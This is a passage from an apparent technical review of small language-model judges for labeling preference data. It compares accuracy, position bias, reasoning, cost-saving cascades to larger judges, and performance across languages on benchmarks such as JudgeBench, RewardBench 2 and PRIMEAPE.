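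Compared with conventional AI labeling of the same number of pairs, this method raised a 2-billion-parameter policy's win rate over the untrained policy from 83% to 92% on harmlessness, from 86% to 93% on helpfulness and from 80% to 88% on summarization, as judged by GPT-4o. Three-quarters of the training pairs needed no judge to label them. A version that apparently used only ordinary pairs, sorted by the reward model's own scores, reached 90%, 88% and 85% on the same tasks, so the order of training seems to account for much of the improvement.

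### Three sizes of Kev

Kev is a family of decision models, which assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question and write no text. Jared Palmer, who released the models in October 2026, built Kev-4B by fine-tuning a Qwen3.5 base model on classification data and similar material. The training data for the three sizes below contains no human preferences, so the models could not learn annotators' habits. Subramanian showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

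| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench verdicts that change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 54.0% | 48.4% | 32.7% | 68.0% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% | 38.6% |
| Kev-9B | 69.1% | 74.7% | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 29.3% |

On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%. The 0.8B judge is near chance on all three tests. The small gain from 4B to 9B, between 0.7 and 2.9 points, doesn't necessarily show a plateau, because the step is little more than one doubling in size. The gain per doubling is 2.1 points on JudgeBench and 2.5 on LLMBar, about the same as for prompted Qwen3.5 judges from 4B to 27B. With only 350 JudgeBench pairs, a difference of 2.5 points could also be due to chance.

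Subramanian reduced the effect of size further by having the judge answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response separately. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy by 9.3 points on LLMBar and 13.7 points on RewardBench 2, leaving it only 0.3 and 2.0 points behind Kev-9B. The checklist made little difference at either size on JudgeBench, as one would expect if the judge can't solve the problem.

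Kev-9B nearly matches Haiku on JudgeBench, but Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's size, so this is little evidence of how many parameters a judge needs. Haiku is 18 points more accurate than Kev-9B on RewardBench 2.

Lee and colleagues' experiments left open how accurate an averaged label is when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, and Subramanian's figures help answer this. A single verdict from Kev-4B is right 63.3% of the time. The verdict changes on 38.6% of pairs, and exactly one of the two orders gives the right answer on each of them, so these pairs contribute 19.3 points to that figure. The other 44.0 points come from the 61.4% of pairs with consistent verdicts, so the judge is right on about 72% of those.

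Averaging over the two orders raises Kev-4B's accuracy to 66.6% without changing the consistent verdicts. The inconsistent pairs therefore contribute 22.6 of those points, so the averaged label is right on about 59% of them. The same calculation gives 51% for Haiku, which states a probability with its verdict. Assuming 50% accuracy on inconsistent pairs is therefore about right for Haiku and slightly too low for Kev-4B, although each estimate is based on only 100 to 135 pairs.

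### Reasoning in place of size

If a small judge fails because it can't solve the problem in one step, letting it work through the problem should help. Subramanian tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. It scored 65.6% on JudgeBench with reasoning off, about the same as Kev-4B, and 84.0% with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Going from Kev-4B to Kev-9B added only 2.5 points.

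On 63% of the pairs, the model reached its reasoning limit before it finished, and the software forced it to answer. These forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the others, so a partial solution seems to be nearly as useful as a complete one. Subramanian tested the reasoning version on each pair in only one order, so its position bias is unknown.

The median judgment with reasoning took 117 seconds on a laptop, while Kev-4B answered six questions about a pair in 0.7 seconds. Reasoning takes so long mainly because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can read a prompt all at once. The difference in computation is probably much smaller. Judging from GPT-5.6's costs, a JudgeBench pair with its instructions takes up roughly 1,500 tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B wrote a median of about 3,300 tokens of reasoning, so it processed about three times as many tokens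 as it would have without reasoning. A judge with 13 billion parameters and no reasoning would need about the same amount of computation, and none of the results for judges of that size suggest a gain of 18 points.

Reasoning doesn't make up the whole difference in capability, because larger models benefit from it too. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 went from 84.4% to 93.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94.7%. The gap between Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.6 shrank from 19 points without reasoning to 9 with it. These two models differ in much more than size, and Subramanian didn't run a larger Qwen3.5 judge with reasoning, so the gain per doubling of model size among reasoning judges is unknown.

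Explanations help much less when the labels record people's preferences. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare responses on five criteria, such as relevance and naturalness, with and without a written rationale before each verdict. Asking for rationales raised scores by 1.4 points on average when judges assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered them by 1.5 points when judges assessed one criterion at a time. With all five assessed at once, the three weakest judges gained 7.0 points, while six of the other nine did worse. The weakest judges also produced many more answers in a readable format, which probably explains much of their gain.

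A judge can argue consistently for the wrong response, so a convincing rationale isn't much evidence that the verdict is right. Human readers looked at rationales for verdicts that disagreed with the human label, without seeing the responses. They could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and found support for the human label in only 2%.

### How much reasoning is enough?

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten models at low and medium reasoning effort. The models judged whether answers to 600 very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam were correct. Changing the effort changed their accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

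This doesn't mean that reasoning is unnecessary on hard pairs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave every judge the verified answer along with the answer to be marked, so the judge never had to solve the question. The result fits Subramanian's finding that judges without reasoning become much more accurate when they have a reference answer. The experiment also had no condition with reasoning switched off.

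The accuracy figures, which average 96.5%, are probably somewhat too high as well. When at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would have counted as correct. On the 47 items where the configurations disagreed more, changing the effort reversed 13.5% of verdicts, but this effect wasn't statistically significant and accuracy barely changed.

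### Sending doubtful pairs to a larger judge

A developer can also let a small judge label the pairs it is confident about and send the rest to a larger one. Subramanian tried this with Kev-4B and Claude Opus 5.5. He calculated Kev-4B's confidence by combining its comparison of the two responses with its separate ratings of each, and he always sent a pair to Opus if Kev-4B's verdict changed when the responses were swapped. He used 30% of the prompts to choose the confidence threshold and the other 70% to test it.

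On JudgeBench, Kev-4B alone was 65.3% accurate and Opus alone was 94.4% accurate. The threshold sent 67% of the pairs to Opus. If the pairs had been chosen at random, the expected accuracy would have been

0.33 × 65.3% + 0.67 × 94.4% ≈ 84.8%

The measured accuracy was 89.5%, so choosing pairs by confidence added almost 5 points. If Opus was as accurate on the pairs it received as on the whole set, Kev-4B was right on about 80% of the pairs it kept.

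Opus costs $13.33 per thousand JudgeBench judgments. The table applies that price and Subramanian's test results to 10,000 pairs. It also includes two stronger decision models as the small judge, pplx-decider 1.2 (27 billion parameters) and Jev 1.14 (size unpublished).

| Labeling method | Pairs sent to Opus | Correct labels | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 100% | 9,440 | $133 |
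| Kev-4B, then Opus | 67% | 8,950 | $93 |
| Jev 1.14, then Opus | 60% | 9,230 | $83 |
| pplx-decider 1.2, then Opus | 41% | 9,150 | $57 |
| Kev-4B alone | 0% | 6,530 | $4 |

Using Kev-4B first saves $40 and adds 490 wrong labels. The 27-billion-parameter judge saves nearly twice as much and adds fewer errors, partly because its confidence better predicts which of its verdicts are wrong. Given a random right verdict and a random wrong one from JudgeBench, Kev-4B is more confident in the right one only 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A weak judge therefore has to pass most of its pairs to the next judge, which uses up most of the savings.

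The 1/(1 − 2e)² rule only works for random errors, and Kev-4B's errors aren't random, so the last row may not be the best bargain, as the rule suggests it is. By the rule, Kev-4B's labels would need about 8.4 times as many pairs as labels from Opus, but would still cost less than a third as much if responses were free. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers, Kev-4B was 87.6% accurate when the correct answer was the more elaborate one and 61.6% accurate when the wrong answer was. GPT-5.6 without reasoning has the same weakness to a lesser degree, with accuracies of 92.2% and 83.6%.

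The threshold also has to suit the data. On RewardBench 2, the 78 items used to choose it were easier than the rest, so Kev-4B sent only 16% of the test items to Opus. Together the two judges were 73.4% accurate, against 90.5% for Opus alone. On the human preferences in MT-Bench, where the larger judge was GPT-5.6 without reasoning, the best policy was to send it no items. Kev-4B scored 83.0% and GPT-5.6 scored 83.5%, but GPT-5.6 cost about ten times as much.

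### Small judges outside English

A pair can also be hard because the judge knows little of the language. The PRIMEAPE benchmark has 2,205 pairs in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, each with a human preference or a tie on five criteria. Two of the model families tested include both a small and a large model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the criteria. Unreadable answers count as errors, so the last two columns show how often the software could read the small judges' answers.

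| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Readable, Llama 8B | Readable, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.3% | 58.7% | 9.0% | 37.8% | 69.0% | 31.3% |
| French | 38.4% | 46.8% | 56.3% | 46.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Spanish | 34.4% | 60.7% | 31.2% | 43.3% | 96.7% | 83.7% |
| Norwegian | 32.3% | 53.3% | 23.6% | 49.8% | 98.2% | 67.2% |
| Hindi | 30.3% | 63.2% | 46.6% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
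| Urdu | 32.1% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 51.3% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| Yoruba | 5.9% | 50.8% | 19.3% | 27.5% | 12.9% | 55.8% |

Small judges don't generally lose more accuracy than large ones outside English. The accuracy gap between small and large judges is widest in English for Qwen, and for Llama only Yoruba has a wider gap than English. In Yoruba, the 8B Llama gave a readable answer only about one time in eight. Those answers were right about 46% of the time, not far below the 70B model's 54%, though the 8B model may have answered mainly the easier questions.

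Much of the table reflects whether a judge followed the required format, which depended heavily on the prompt. With a different English prompt, Qwen2.5 7B gave readable answers 99.4% of the time, the 72B model did so only 43.3% of the time, and the 7B model scored higher. Mikhailov and colleagues chose one prompt per language for all twelve judges, so a developer who adapted the prompt to a small judge would probably get better results.

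Averaging over five criteria also gives a lot of weight to ties, which make up 95% of the safety labels and 72% of the truthfulness labels. Overall quality is closer to an ordinary preference label, because people called a tie on only 14% of pairs. On that criterion, the scores of the two Llama judges differ by 6 points in English, 19 in Hindi and 32 in Yoruba when the three possible answers are weighted equally. The differences for Qwen are 18, 13 and 19 points. This suggests that a small Llama judge is a riskier choice in Hindi and Yoruba, but the evidence is limited. Each of these languages has 200 pairs from only 20 prompts, and one person labeled each pair before a second checked it.

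The small judges also had the strongest position bias. When shown each pair in both orders, Qwen2.5 7B chose the first response both times on 46% of comparisons, compared with 9% for the 72B model. PaLM 2 XS and the smallest Qwen3.5 judges favored the second response, so size doesn't predict the direction of the bias.

In Yoruba, training seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.2%, compared with 59.3% in English, while Qwen3-32B, one of the best judges in the other languages, fell to 37.1%. GPT-4o mini, a low-cost model, scored 56.7%, about twice the score of Qwen2.5 72B.
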